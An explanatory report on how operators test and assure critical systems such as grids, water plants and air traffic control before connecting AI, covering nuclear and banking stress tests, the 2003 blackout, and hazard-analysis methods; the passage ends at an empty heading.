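# Testing and Assuring Critical Systems Before AI Is Connected to Them

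## Critical systems, coupling and failure

A critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cut off an essential service such as power or water. Examples include power grids, water works, air traffic control and nuclear plants. Such systems make up much of what governments call critical infrastructure, which US law defines as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Operators have run critical systems with automatic controls and statistical models for decades. More recently, they have adopted machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from training data instead of following rules an engineer wrote. They use it for advice and, in some places, for control.

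Before connecting AI to a critical system, an operator needs good reason to believe that the combined system will stay safe. Engineers use the term "assurance" for both justified confidence that a system will not fail harmfully more often than a stated limit and the work of establishing that confidence. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out that a faulty AI model at a bank may produce an unneeded fraud alert, while a faulty control system at a utility may cut off power or water. They see a repeat of the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with.

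### Operational technology and the Purdue model

Operational technology (OT) is the computers, controllers and sensors that run physical processes, as distinct from office IT. A wrong value in OT can move a valve or a dam gate. Engineers usually map OT with the Purdue model, which sorts devices and networks into levels, from the physical process at the bottom to the business at the top. In joint guidance from 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, used the model with its top two levels combined to show where AI already appears or could appear.

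| Level | What it contains | One use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | Supplying the data on which predictive models train |
| 1 | Local controllers of a single process or line | A small pre-trained model that detects anomalies on the spot |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line, including the operators' screens | Picking up early signs of equipment trouble and alerting an operator |
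| 3 | Supervision of a whole site, including its store of past data | Predicting when equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Language models and AI agents that streamline business processes |

Most of the AI models used at levels 0 to 3 are predictive. Large language models, which take instructions and reply in ordinary language, are typically used at levels 4 and 5, sometimes with data exported from the plant.

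### Advising, acting under supervision, acting alone

An AI at any level of the Purdue model may advise an operator, act while an operator supervises, or act alone. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, publishes a scale with much the same steps. Level 0 covers analysis with no link to a decision. At Level 1 the AI helps people gather information, analyse it or decide. At Level 2 it makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with limited or no human intervention in real time. In a proposed extension of its guidance, EASA considers Level 3 operations in which the human is remote or absent. The US nuclear regulator drafted a similar scale, from human decision-making at Level 1 to full autonomy at Level 4, according to Nextgov's *Regulatory Agency Issues First Document Addressing AI in Nuclear Operations* (2022).

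The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses a tool called SMART to advise the people who plan American air traffic. The agency began limited use around Washington on 21 September 2026, and seven weeks later it announced an extension to the airspace of all 22 en route control centres. SMART draws on 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to find places where traffic may exceed capacity. According to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026), FAA specialists review the data and send recommendations to a national command centre, which passes them to the facilities concerned, where local managers decide whether to act. *Flying* reported before the launch that controllers would still be responsible for separating aircraft. The FAA says the tool has helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes each. More than two dozen lawmakers had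 called for a pause and asked how the agency had tested the system for safety and trained its staff. The FAA did not answer those questions in its November update.

The Swiss grid operator, Swissgrid, now uses an automated tool to help balance supply and demand. The two must match at every moment to hold the grid's frequency at 50 hertz, and when they drift apart Swissgrid buys "control energy", which is extra or reduced generation, to close the gap. According to Swissgrid (2026), its tool for this, the Optimizer, began as decision support that control-room staff hardly used, partly because using it took so much time. Between January and May 2025 the company turned it into an autopilot that works out the control energy required, selects the cheapest offers and activates them, while staff keep an overview and regularly check the results. One of Swissgrid's reasons was that the task is too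 complex for people to analyse in real time. If so, the staff who check the results cannot easily redo the analysis as it happens.

The best-documented case of AI acting alone is in South Korean drinking water. At the Hwaseong plant of the state company K-water, AI controls all eight treatment processes, from the intake valves to ozone dosing. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes how models trained on one to three years of plant data take in live measurements, compute new settings every one to five minutes and send them to valves, dosing pumps and other equipment. To dose coagulant, the chemical that makes dirt clump and settle, the software first sorts the raw water into one of ten types and then predicts the dose. K-water says 43 plants have the system. A delegation from the American Water Works Association visited Hwaseong in November 2025, and AWWA (2025) also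 describes AI running the major processes. The AI acts alone in individual decisions, but the plant still has staff. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government recorded minimal human involvement in setting the doses, but 25 employees working shifts in teams of four.

These three cases are further along than most. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot* notes that most AI tools in the energy sector have so far been used to forecast things such as demand or prices.

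### Faults, errors and failures

K-water advertises "zero human error" as a benefit of its system. This is true in the narrow sense that no tired operator misreads a dosing table, but the plant may not have fewer ways to go wrong. Engineers have more exact terms for these problems. A fault is a defect, an error is the wrong internal state it produces, and a failure is the departure from required behaviour that may follow. A hazard is a system state that leads to harm in some circumstances.

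Suppose someone enters the wrong wheel diameter in a train's speed controller. This is a fault, and it leads to an error when the controller computes a speed below the true one. A failure occurs once the train exceeds its speed limit. The excessive speed is a hazard, which may cause no harm on a straight, empty track but can kill people if the train is approaching a sharp curve.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) arranges these ideas in a model with four states: OK, error, safe failure and unsafe failure. Each strategy for building dependable systems corresponds to a move between states. Fault avoidance uses rigorous design to keep the system from passing from OK to error. Fault tolerance returns it from error to OK, as when a second speed sensor exposes the wrong value in time. If that fails, failure management tries to make the failure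 a safe one, in which the train halts and staff take it out of service. A crash is an unsafe failure. Recovery from an unsafe failure, which the paper calls resilience, may involve great loss and a revision of the signalling system. A stopped train is usually safe, but a power grid that stops cuts off the service it exists to provide, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

Bloomfield and Rushby apply the model to AI. Fault avoidance depends on understanding how a component works inside, which they judge infeasible at present for machine learning because its behaviour comes from training and is opaque to inspection. So they rely mostly on fault tolerance, with other components guarding the AI, and on resilience where society can accept some failures. But a guard can catch an error only if someone has defined what counts as one.

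### When every part works

A component failure occurs when one part departs from its specification, while a system failure occurs when parts that each work as specified interact in a way that nobody foresaw. Bloomfield and Rushby classify many of the best-known disasters as system failures or as a mixture of the two, where a broken part sets off a wider failure. Their examples include Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, the crash of Air France 447 and the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket.

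The Ariane 5 rocket is the clearest example. It broke up about forty seconds into its flight in June 1996. Part of its guidance software came from the older Ariane 4, where it had worked. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, so one number grew too large for the space the software reserved for it. The main and backup units ran the same code and shut down almost together. They failed because the software met Ariane 4's requirements rather than Ariane 5's, not because any part had broken.

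Verification shows that a system meets its specification and that the specification meets the requirements. Validation shows that the requirements would keep the system safe in the surroundings where it will work. The Ariane code would have passed a perfect verification against the Ariane 4 requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the assumptions about a system's surroundings to be often the hardest and most fault-prone part of the work. They attribute many system failures to drawing the system's boundary too narrowly, around the machine and its immediate users. AI that handles language makes the boundary harder to draw, because people use it for far more of their work than the designers expect. As of June 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby also considered AI unreliable enough to be a significant source of component failure.

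### Perrow's two dimensions

The best-known theory of system failures comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who sorted technologies along two dimensions in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*.

Interactive complexity is the extent to which parts affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. The opposite is linearity, as in an assembly line, where a stoppage at one station has an obvious effect on the next. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly and unavoidably affects another. In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot be delayed, steps must follow a fixed order, and there is little slack in time, materials or staff. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department can go unresolved for weeks without harming the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly linear. Perrow rated power grids as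 similar to dams, and nuclear plants as high in both complexity and coupling.

Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that combine complex interactions with tight coupling. He called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, though they could still be rare. Complex interactions require operators on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, because no manual covers the situation. Tight coupling leaves no time to investigate, so it requires immediate, drilled obedience to a central plan. Perrow argued that an organisation cannot be set up for both. Extra safety devices do not reliably solve the problem, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open while a control-room light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. A high water reading elsewhere misled operators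 into cutting back the emergency cooling that the reactor core needed.

A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied with studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a utility with a nuclear plant, all of which ran hazardous technology with very few accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. On a carrier's deck, the researchers found the combination that Perrow had ruled out. Routine work followed rank, but when the tempo rose, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Constant training and overlapping checks by spare staff made this possible.

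The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of close calls with American nuclear weapons, and sided mostly with Perrow. He found that some safety devices had themselves caused trouble, and that secrecy and fear of blame had kept organisations from learning. The dispute is hard to settle because a long record without disasters fits both accounts, and there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling. The two dimensions help an engineer decide where to look more than they help predict how often a given plant will fail.

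### What an AI connection changes

CISA and ASD's ACSC list "tighter coupling of actions" among the effects of AI in OT, with a higher risk of cascading failure. Hwaseong illustrates how AI can tighten coupling. Before the AI, operators tested the water in a laboratory, consulted a reference table and adjusted the dose by hand, which took more than half an hour when water quality changed suddenly. The AI adjusts the dose within minutes. The delay was a weakness because badly dosed water kept flowing in the meantime, but it was also slack in Perrow's sense, because it gave somebody time to notice an absurd reading. SMART leaves most of that slack in place because its recommendations pass through a chain of people before any rerouting.

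AI can also loosen coupling by giving operators more time to act. Swissgrid's tool gives an early forecast of how much control energy the grid will need, and SMART is meant to find congestion before it builds. The benefit depends largely on whether operators keep the extra time or let the automation use it.

AI can also make a system more complex in ways that are harder to notice. In Shin's account of Hwaseong, the same raw-water turbidity readings feed both the model that sets the coagulant dose and the model that schedules sludge removal, and the sludge model also uses the chemical dose as an input. A single bad sensor could therefore mislead two processes at once, and the laboratory test that might have exposed it is no longer part of the dosing process. Voltage control in Japan has changed in a similar way. Fukuzawa, Asami and Osaki (2026), in *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence for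 Voltage and Reactive Power Control*, explain that their company, Chubu Electric Power Grid, used to hold generators to voltages calculated in advance for the most severe conditions. Since May 2023, an AI trained on a year of grid data has computed settings from live data to assist the operators. These settings suit current conditions better and should reduce equipment switching, but unlike the old fixed values, they depend on live measurements and a trained model. The two cyber agencies warn that a change to the process itself can make such a model less accurate, so work in one part of a plant may degrade decisions in another with no visible link between them.

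The Berkeley group's answer to Perrow depended on practised people with the time and authority to intervene. Connecting AI could weaken this safeguard too. The agencies expect heavy reliance on AI to erode manual skills, and Pendleton and colleagues foresee fewer opportunities for humans to intervene in real time or reverse course.

They add that "the dependencies run both ways". AI needs data centres, which need power and water, and it needs telecommunications to carry its data. The California grid operator's pilot AI tool for managing outages runs entirely in its software supplier's data centres, Latitude Media reports, so the tool itself needs electricity and a working connection. Backup generators can power the data centres for a while, but they can't restore a broken network link. For Saman Zonouz, a grid security specialist quoted in Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to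 Chart the Future of AI* (2026), the goal is a grid that keeps operating safely even when the AI has failed or an attacker has compromised it.

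## What a stress test is

A stress test is a way to find out how a system behaves under conditions beyond those its designers planned for, and at what point it stops working. Engineers and regulators use stress tests for questions that can't be answered by watching a system on a normal day, such as whether a grid or a water works would keep running after its AI failed. The result is often a distance or a time, such as how much higher water could rise before it flooded the pumps, or how many hours the batteries would last.

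Other tests have different purposes, as the coagulant dosing at K-water's Hwaseong plant can illustrate. An acceptance test would check that the software meets its specification, for example that it doses within an agreed tolerance on the kinds of raw water listed in the contract. A benchmark would compare the scores of several dosing models on the same data. In a load test, engineers would add sensors and shorten the reporting interval to see whether the software can keep up with the busiest day they expect. In red teaming, people act as attackers and look for ways to make the system misbehave. For a stress test, the engineers might suppose that the river turns muddier than it ever did in the training data, that a turbidity sensor then fails, and that the next shift cannot reach the plant. They would work out at what point unsafe water would leave the plant, since software that meets its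 specification and scores highest on the benchmark may still have almost no safety margin.

People in cybersecurity use the term more loosely. Security Magazine applies it to tests of heavy traffic, simulated attacks and recovery from backups. The Bank of England separates security testing from stress testing. Its CBEST framework tests security using intelligence about real attackers, while in its Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, firms assume a disruption has already happened and work through the consequences.

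### The nuclear stress tests after Fukushima

The fullest precedent comes from nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the emergency diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high, more than twice what the plant's defences allowed for, flooded nearly all the generators and wrecked the pumps that carried heat to the sea. Three reactor cores melted. The generators were meant to back each other up, but the same flood disabled nearly all of them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which parts that should be independent fail together for one reason.

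Two weeks later the EU's heads of government asked for a safety review of every nuclear plant in the Union. The European Commission and ENSREG, the group of Europe's national nuclear regulators, agreed the terms in May. Fifteen EU countries took part voluntarily, along with Switzerland and Ukraine. ENSREG's *Peer review report* (2012) defines the stress test as a "targeted reassessment" of each plant's safety margins, given what had happened at Fukushima. The test went further than the evaluations that plants undergo for a licence or periodic review.

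It covered three areas, which follow the course of an accident:

- **Extreme natural events:** earthquakes, floods and extreme weather.
- **Loss of power and cooling:** the loss of electricity, of the "ultimate heat sink" (the sea, river or air that takes up the plant's heat), or of both, whatever the cause.
- **Severe accident management:** what staff could still do once the fuel was melting, and how they would keep radioactive material inside the building.

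ENSREG's terms required operators to assume that their lines of defence failed one after another, however improbable each loss was. Safety analyses usually leave out such combinations when they seem too unlikely to matter. In the stress test, a plant would lose its grid connection, then its main diesel generators, then any remaining backup. At each step, the operator had to say how long the fuel would stay intact and what staff could do in that time. Operators also had to assume that no heavy equipment could reach the site for 72 hours.

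The practical advantage of this rule is that nobody has to agree on the probabilities first. At Fukushima the estimates were a large part of the problem. The European Commission's *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012) attributes the underestimate of the tsunami hazard mostly to human, systemic and organisational factors, and concludes that reactors need protection even against accidents that experts have judged highly improbable. The disadvantage is that the method doesn't show which scenario to spend money on first. The Commission acknowledged that regulators would still need criteria for ranking the improvements.

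### Margins and cliff edges

A safety margin is the difference between the conditions an operator expects and the conditions at which the system becomes unsafe. If a site expects floods of up to five metres and its pumps fail at five and a half, the margin is half a metre.

Operators need to know how large the margin is and what happens when it runs out, which differs between systems. Nuclear Engineering International describes a cliff-edge effect as one "in which a relatively small change has a major effect". For example, water ten centimetres below the top of a dyke does no damage, but a rise of twenty centimetres can flood the whole site. Similarly, staff at a plant that has lost every other source of power can read its instruments and move some of its valves only until the batteries run flat. When performance falls off gradually, staff get some warning and some time to respond. At a cliff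 edge they may get neither, so it helps to know in advance where the edge is.

The tests were weakest at measuring margins, which they were meant to reassess. Nuclear Engineering International reported that only a few countries quantified how far an earthquake or flood could exceed the design basis (the conditions the plant must withstand) before their plants reached a cliff edge. Most only asserted that their margins were sufficient. ENSREG's review board found the same inconsistency and recommended that Europe's regulators write common guidance on assessing margins.

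### Peer review and what plants had to change

Operators assessed their own plants by the end of October 2011, and national regulators reviewed the assessments by the end of December. Experts from other countries then reviewed the regulators' reports. More than 70 reviewers from 24 countries took part. They sent the regulators over 2,000 written questions and met in Luxembourg for two weeks to question each country in person. Teams of eight then went to every participating country and visited a plant in each. A regulator could comment on the draft about its own country, but the visiting team had the final say. The national reports are public.

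Nearly all of this was analysis. Nobody cut the power to a running reactor as a test, so the results are only as reliable as the calculations, drawings and inspections behind them.

Even so, the tests found specific problems. The Commission reported that in four reactors, in two countries, operators would have less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all electrical power, the heat sink or both. Ten reactors had no earthquake instruments on site. In many cases plants had still not carried out measures that the industry had agreed after Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. National regulators concluded that no plant had to close for technical reasons, including those with the four reactors. A check against the existing requirements might never have revealed how little time the operators of those reactors would have.

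The reviews identified hundreds of improvements, and practically every plant needed some. Countries bought mobile diesel generators, installed equipment hardened against extreme events and trained staff for severe accidents. In France the tests led to what *Approval of the report on the results of stress tests*, from the nuclear regulator ASN, calls a "hardened safety core", meant to keep the basic safety functions under control in extreme situations. Using French data, the Commission made an early estimate that the improvements would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor, or roughly €10 billion to €25 billion for the 132 reactors then operating in the EU.

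### Criticisms and replies

Greenpeace's *Critical Review of EU Stress Test* (2012) saw some value in the method, saying the best outcome could be an analysis of multiple faults and common-cause failures at each site. Its main complaint was that the tests left out ageing and design faults. This is a serious objection, because a pipe that has been in use for thirty years may not have the margin that engineers calculated from its drawings. The Commission came close to conceding the point when it recommended that regulators consider ageing in future reviews, together with accidents at several reactors on one site and the protection of stored spent fuel.

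Campaigners also wanted the tests to cover emergency planning outside the plants. The Commission's own figures supported their case, showing that 111 reactors in the EU had more than 100,000 people living within 30 kilometres. ENSREG's board replied that the subject was important but outside its mandate, and the Commission launched a study of it. A separate group of security experts considered sabotage, looking at practice across the EU but not at individual plants.

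Critics also objected to how the tests were carried out. Greenpeace's *Nuclear Stress Tests* (2012) criticised the haste of the operators and the reviewers. A summary of the critical review, published by the anti-nuclear information service WISE, complained that the tests had no pass or fail criteria and that the people running and vetting them were not impartial. *Stress tests and Peer Review Process* (2012), a joint statement by ENSREG and the European Commission, defends the work as exceptional in quantity and quality. The scale of the review fairly answers the charge of haste, but it answers the charge of partiality less well, because most of the reviewers were themselves regulators. However, foreign reviewers have less reason to protect a particular plant.

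The Commission had no legal power to pass or fail plants, because national authorities are responsible for nuclear safety. A test that looks for a breaking point also only produces a measurement, and somebody still has to decide how much margin is enough. The critics were right that nobody had decided this beforehand. If regulators had said in advance that a reactor must survive some number of hours without power, the four reactors that could last less than an hour would have failed. Instead, each country wrote an action plan by the end of 2012, for a further round of peer review in 2013.

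Despite these complaints, many countries outside the EU have since carried out assessments based on the model, according to ENSREG's *Nuclear safety stress tests*.

### Infrastructure and banks

In September 2022, explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines under the Baltic Sea. That December, the EU's governments adopted a recommendation that member states encourage operators of critical infrastructure to run stress tests against deliberate, man-made threats. It gave priority to energy first, then to digital infrastructure, transport and space. The recommendation is not binding, but it provides for common principles so that countries test in comparable ways. The results are hard to publish as openly as those of nuclear stress tests, because a detailed account of where a pipeline or substation would fail would also be useful to a saboteur. Outsiders therefore have much less information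 with which to judge these tests.

Bank supervisors' best-known stress tests assess whether a bank's capital would survive a deep recession, but a newer type deals with computer failures. In January 2024 the European Central Bank (ECB) began testing 109 banks under a fictitious scenario in which every preventive measure had failed and a cyberattack had badly damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. According to ECB (2024), the banks had to show that they could respond by activating crisis plans, telling customers and authorities, working out which services were affected and finding workarounds. They also had to show that they could recover by restoring data from backups and getting the affected systems running again.

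All 109 banks answered a questionnaire and sent in documents. A sample of 28 also had to perform an actual recovery of their IT systems, prove that it had worked and host a visit from supervisors, so the ECB could assess those banks on more than their plans.

The ECB's published finding was that banks had response and recovery frameworks but still had work to do. Reuters' *ECB's cyber security test shows 'room for improvement' for banks* (2024) lists keeping the business running after a hack first among the weak points. The ECB also wanted banks to meet their own recovery targets and properly assess how much they depend on outside technology suppliers. Each bank received its results privately, and the ECB's statement gives no figure for how many of the 28 recovered in time.

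The ECB test and the nuclear tests both assume that prevention has failed. But the ECB chose a "severe but plausible" incident, so its test still depends on a judgement of likelihood. The nuclear terms also removed the recovery measures one by one, which the ECB's published scenario does not do. What counts as plausible can also change. In *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Bailey (2026), writing as governor of the Bank of England, told the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, raises the standard such scenarios must meet because it is likely to make attacks faster, more complex and easier to scale.

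The Bank of England runs its own series of stress tests, described in its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank plans to add frontier AI to the series in 2027.

| Year | Scenario | Findings or status |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A disruption that affects the integrity of data in a retail payments scheme | Firms should plan to soften the harm, for example by giving customers credit, as well as look for another way to deliver payments |
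| 2024 | Disruption of wholesale financial services | Firms need a better grasp of their own role in financial stability and of what disconnecting from shared market infrastructure involves |
| 2026 | Disruption at a cloud provider and other outside suppliers | Under way, with findings due in summer 2027 |
| 2027 | A scenario involving frontier AI | Planned |

Participants in the 2022 and 2024 tests modelled the effects of the disruption. The 2022 test found that a firm that cannot repair a service quickly may still be able to keep its customers from harm in the meantime. This applies well beyond banking, and a test that measured only repair time would not show it.

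### When the service relies on AI

In their December 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, Pendleton and colleagues call for governments and businesses to apply to AI the best practices that have made earlier technologies less risky to adopt. They want this done now, before AI is built so deeply into infrastructure that problems become too expensive to fix. In January 2024 they warned about the concentration of essential systems in a handful of cloud companies, and they see several large outages since then as confirmation.

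A service that relies on AI can lose the AI, much as a nuclear plant can lose its grid connection. The AI may be unavailable, respond late, produce wrong outputs without warning, or fail at many operators at once.

Unavailability is the simplest case and the closest to what supervisors already test. Britain's financial sector rehearsed the loss of a global cloud provider in October 2026, and the Bank of England's current stress test uses a related scenario. An AI tool that runs in a supplier's data centres, as the California grid operator's outage pilot does, could become unavailable in the same way. KPMG (2026) reports that over 90% of banking executives believe their bank would cope if AI failed on a large scale, but about half have run only one scenario test for it and more than a quarter have run none. KPMG sells advice to banks, so it has an interest in finding them unprepared. Even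 so, executives' confidence is weak evidence that an untested bank would cope.

An AI that is wrong without warning is harder to deal with, because nothing prompts staff to switch to the fallback (conventional automation or manual operation). The nearest published precedent is the Bank of England's 2022 scenario, in which the problem was the integrity of the data and not just an outage. A late output can also be wrong without warning. At Hwaseong, a dose the software calculated for water that has already gone past may be wrong for the water now arriving. The bank supervisors' published scenarios cover outages and damaged data but do not single out delay.

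Simultaneous failure at many operators has had the most attention. Bailey wrote that the Bank's work on AI scenarios would probably have to give more weight to "simultaneous multi-firm disruption" and to linked failures across technology supply chains. He said the Bank was also considering whether the most important services need stronger means of recovery, such as rebuilding systems from bare hardware in an isolated environment, or a stand-in facility that delivers a minimum level of service. Disruption can also happen without an attack. If AI finds software flaws much faster, firms will have to install many more fixes in a hurry, which Bailey warned could cause errors and outages. In July 2024 a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, including some at airlines, hospitals and banks.

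Shared suppliers are a large part of the worry. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says AI is deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers, and the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns of heavy reliance on a small cluster of outside suppliers. AI systems from different suppliers could also fail together by reacting alike. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports officials' concern that AI trading agents might respond to a shock in similar ways and make it worse. The market as a whole could then fail even if each agent worked as its designers intended. According to MPA's *Bank of England to stress test AI risk to UK's financial system*, the Bank is working with other central banks on stress tests of this herding.

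As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have run a stress test in which the AI behind an essential service fails. Several exercises are planned. The Bank of England will hold one in 2027, and British financial authorities have scheduled another for December 2026 on how they would coordinate during simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI. The G7's finance ministers have approved tabletop drills, in which officials talk through a scenario, according to *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026). In most of these plans, though, AI is mainly a tool for attackers. A bank could do well in such an exercise and still not know what would happen if its own models gave bad answers.

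The same distinction matters for the power grid. US Energy Department officials say AI is helping them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). Using AI to examine the grid doesn't show how well a grid that relied on AI would run without it.

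## Finding the ways a human-machine system can fail

A stress test can only check for failures that somebody has thought of. Engineers search for possible failures through hazard analysis, which identifies system states that could lead to harm and how the system could reach them. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) places hazard analysis early in the development of a critical system. Engineers first describe the system's surroundings and what the system must do. They then look for circumstances in which the two together could cause harm, such as an autopilot pitching an aircraft's nose down without a command. They write safety requirements based on these hazards and check that the requirements address every one.

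If a hazard is missing from the hazard list, no requirement will address it and probably no test will either. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify the system against its safety requirements. Investigators have attributed the accidents, including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, to requirements that did not address the hazards, which can indicate a flaw in the hazard analysis.

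### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada where about 50 million people lived. It started in northern Ohio, in the part of the grid that the utility FirstEnergy controlled. The blackout is a useful case for comparing methods of hazard analysis because the official report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004), describes the afternoon almost minute by minute.

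FirstEnergy's operators watched the grid through an energy management system, a set of computers that collects measurements and raises an alarm when a line disconnects or a value passes its limit. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software stalled while processing an event and produced no more alarms. FirstEnergy had no second alarm to signal that this software had failed. Most of the system went on collecting accurate data, so the operators could still have found trouble by searching their screens, but they didn't because they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was fine.

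At 14:41 the server running the alarm software failed, and a backup took over automatically. The software was still stalled when it moved to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Each failure triggered an automatic page to IT staff, who did not tell the control room. At 15:08 the IT staff restarted the main server, checked that the expected processes were running and believed they had fixed the problem. They did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working, and the alarms were still frozen.

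Meanwhile FirstEnergy lost three high-voltage lines in 36 minutes.

| Time | Line | Load at failure, as a share of the line's emergency rating |
|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | Harding-Chamberlin | 44% |
| 15:32 | Hanna-Juniper | 88% |
| 15:41 | Star-South Canton | 93% |

Each line failed because it touched an overgrown tree, not because it was overloaded, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. A neighbouring utility, AEP, called at 14:32 about a brief earlier trip of the Star-South Canton line, but FirstEnergy's operator had no matching alarm and dismissed the report. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from NERC, the North American grid's reliability council, found that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the alarm software.

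The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which coordinated reliability across the region, could have warned them. Its software estimated the state of the grid every five minutes, and a second program calculated what would happen if another part of the grid failed. Around midday an analyst switched off the automatic runs to fix a data problem, forgot to switch them back on and went to lunch. By the time somebody noticed, at about 14:40, a line in another company's area had failed. MISO's model still showed the line in service, so the software could not find a solution that fitted both the model and the measurements. The line's failure had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid, but it helped keep MISO's tools from working properly until 16:04, about two minutes before the blackout began to cascade.

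### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from a system's parts. Analysts list the parts in a description of the design and ask how each one could fail. For each failure mode, they identify the possible causes and the effects on the system. They then score the severity of the worst effect, the likelihood of the failure and the difficulty of detecting it, and multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number". They record the analysis in a table, with recommended actions for the failure modes that need them.

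An FMEA of FirstEnergy's control room could have included the failure "alarm software stops without warning", which would have scored badly on detection. A component-based method like this could therefore have found one of the day's main weaknesses. It would also have listed a generator tripping, a line touching a tree and a server crashing. But because it examines failures one at a time, it would not readily show what happens when a line fails while the alarms are silent and MISO's software is switched off.

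The scoring can also mislead. On the usual scales of one to ten, a failure that scores ten for severity and one each for occurrence and detection has a product of ten, and so does a minor failure that scores two for severity, five for occurrence and one for detection. Analysts who rank failures by this product would give a rare catastrophe the same priority as a fairly common nuisance.

### Fault trees

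A fault tree works backward from one bad outcome, the "top event", to its possible causes. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. Analysts use a description of the design to work out what could directly cause the top event, then what could cause each of those causes, until they reach basic events that they don't need to break down further. An OR gate joins causes when any one is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur.

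If the basic events are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities, and an OR gate with input probabilities p and q gives 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), which is very close to p + q when both are small.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely and colleagues, 1981) has a small example in which a pump fills a pressure tank. When the tank is full, a pressure switch opens and a relay cuts the pump's power. If the switch sticks, a timer circuit should stop the pump through the same relay. The top event is a burst tank. With the handbook's illustrative probabilities, the calculation runs as follows:

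- **The timer circuit fails (OR).** Any of three parts can cause this, so the probability is 0.0001 + 0.00003 + 0.00003 = 0.00016.
- **The pressure switch sticks and the timer circuit fails (AND).** The switch sticks with a probability of 0.0001, so the two together have a probability of 0.0001 × 0.00016 = 0.000000016.
- **The tank bursts (OR).** A defect in the tank (0.000005), a stuck relay (0.00003) or the combination above can cause this, which gives about 0.000035.

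The relay accounts for about 86% of the total because both the normal and the emergency shut-off depend on it. A second timer would hardly change the total, while a second, separate relay could greatly reduce it. Analysts look for such weak points by listing the "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event, and here the relay's failure is a cut set on its own.

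Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate is valid only if the events are independent. Suppose FirstEnergy's main and backup servers had each failed on one day in a thousand. Treating the failures as independent would give a loss of both on one day in a million. But the backup inherited the fault that had helped bring down the main server, so the chance of losing both was far higher. Analysts can add a common-cause event to the tree, but only if they think of it. To calculate the probability of the top event, they also need a probability for every basic event, which is hard to justify for human error or for a machine-learning model in unfamiliar conditions. Even without probabilities, the tree shows which combinations of events are dangerous.

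### HAZOP

Chemical engineers at the British company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A team of people who know the plant goes through its drawings one section at a time. For each section they state what the designers intended, such as a certain flow at a certain pressure, and then apply a list of guidewords to it. Each guideword suggests a deviation, and the team discusses what could cause it, what would follow and which safeguards exist. On a pipe that feeds coagulant into raw water, the standard guidewords might suggest these deviations:

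| Guideword | Possible deviation |
|---|---|
| No | No coagulant flows |
| More, less | The dose is too high or too low |
| As well as | A contaminant enters with the coagulant |
| Part of | One ingredient of a blended coagulant is missing |
| Reverse | Raw water flows back into the coagulant tank |
| Other than | The tank contains a different chemical |
| Early, late | The dose arrives before or after the water it was meant for |

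A HAZOP can find problems that an FMEA would miss, because a deviation can occur without a broken part, as when a driver fills the tank with the wrong chemical. The method has two main limits. The team takes the design intention as given, so it may not question a dose that is wrong by design. It also examines the plant section by section, so it can easily miss interactions between distant parts. Engineers have adapted the guidewords to software and data, where "no alarm" or "late alarm" would be obvious deviations to discuss.

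### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

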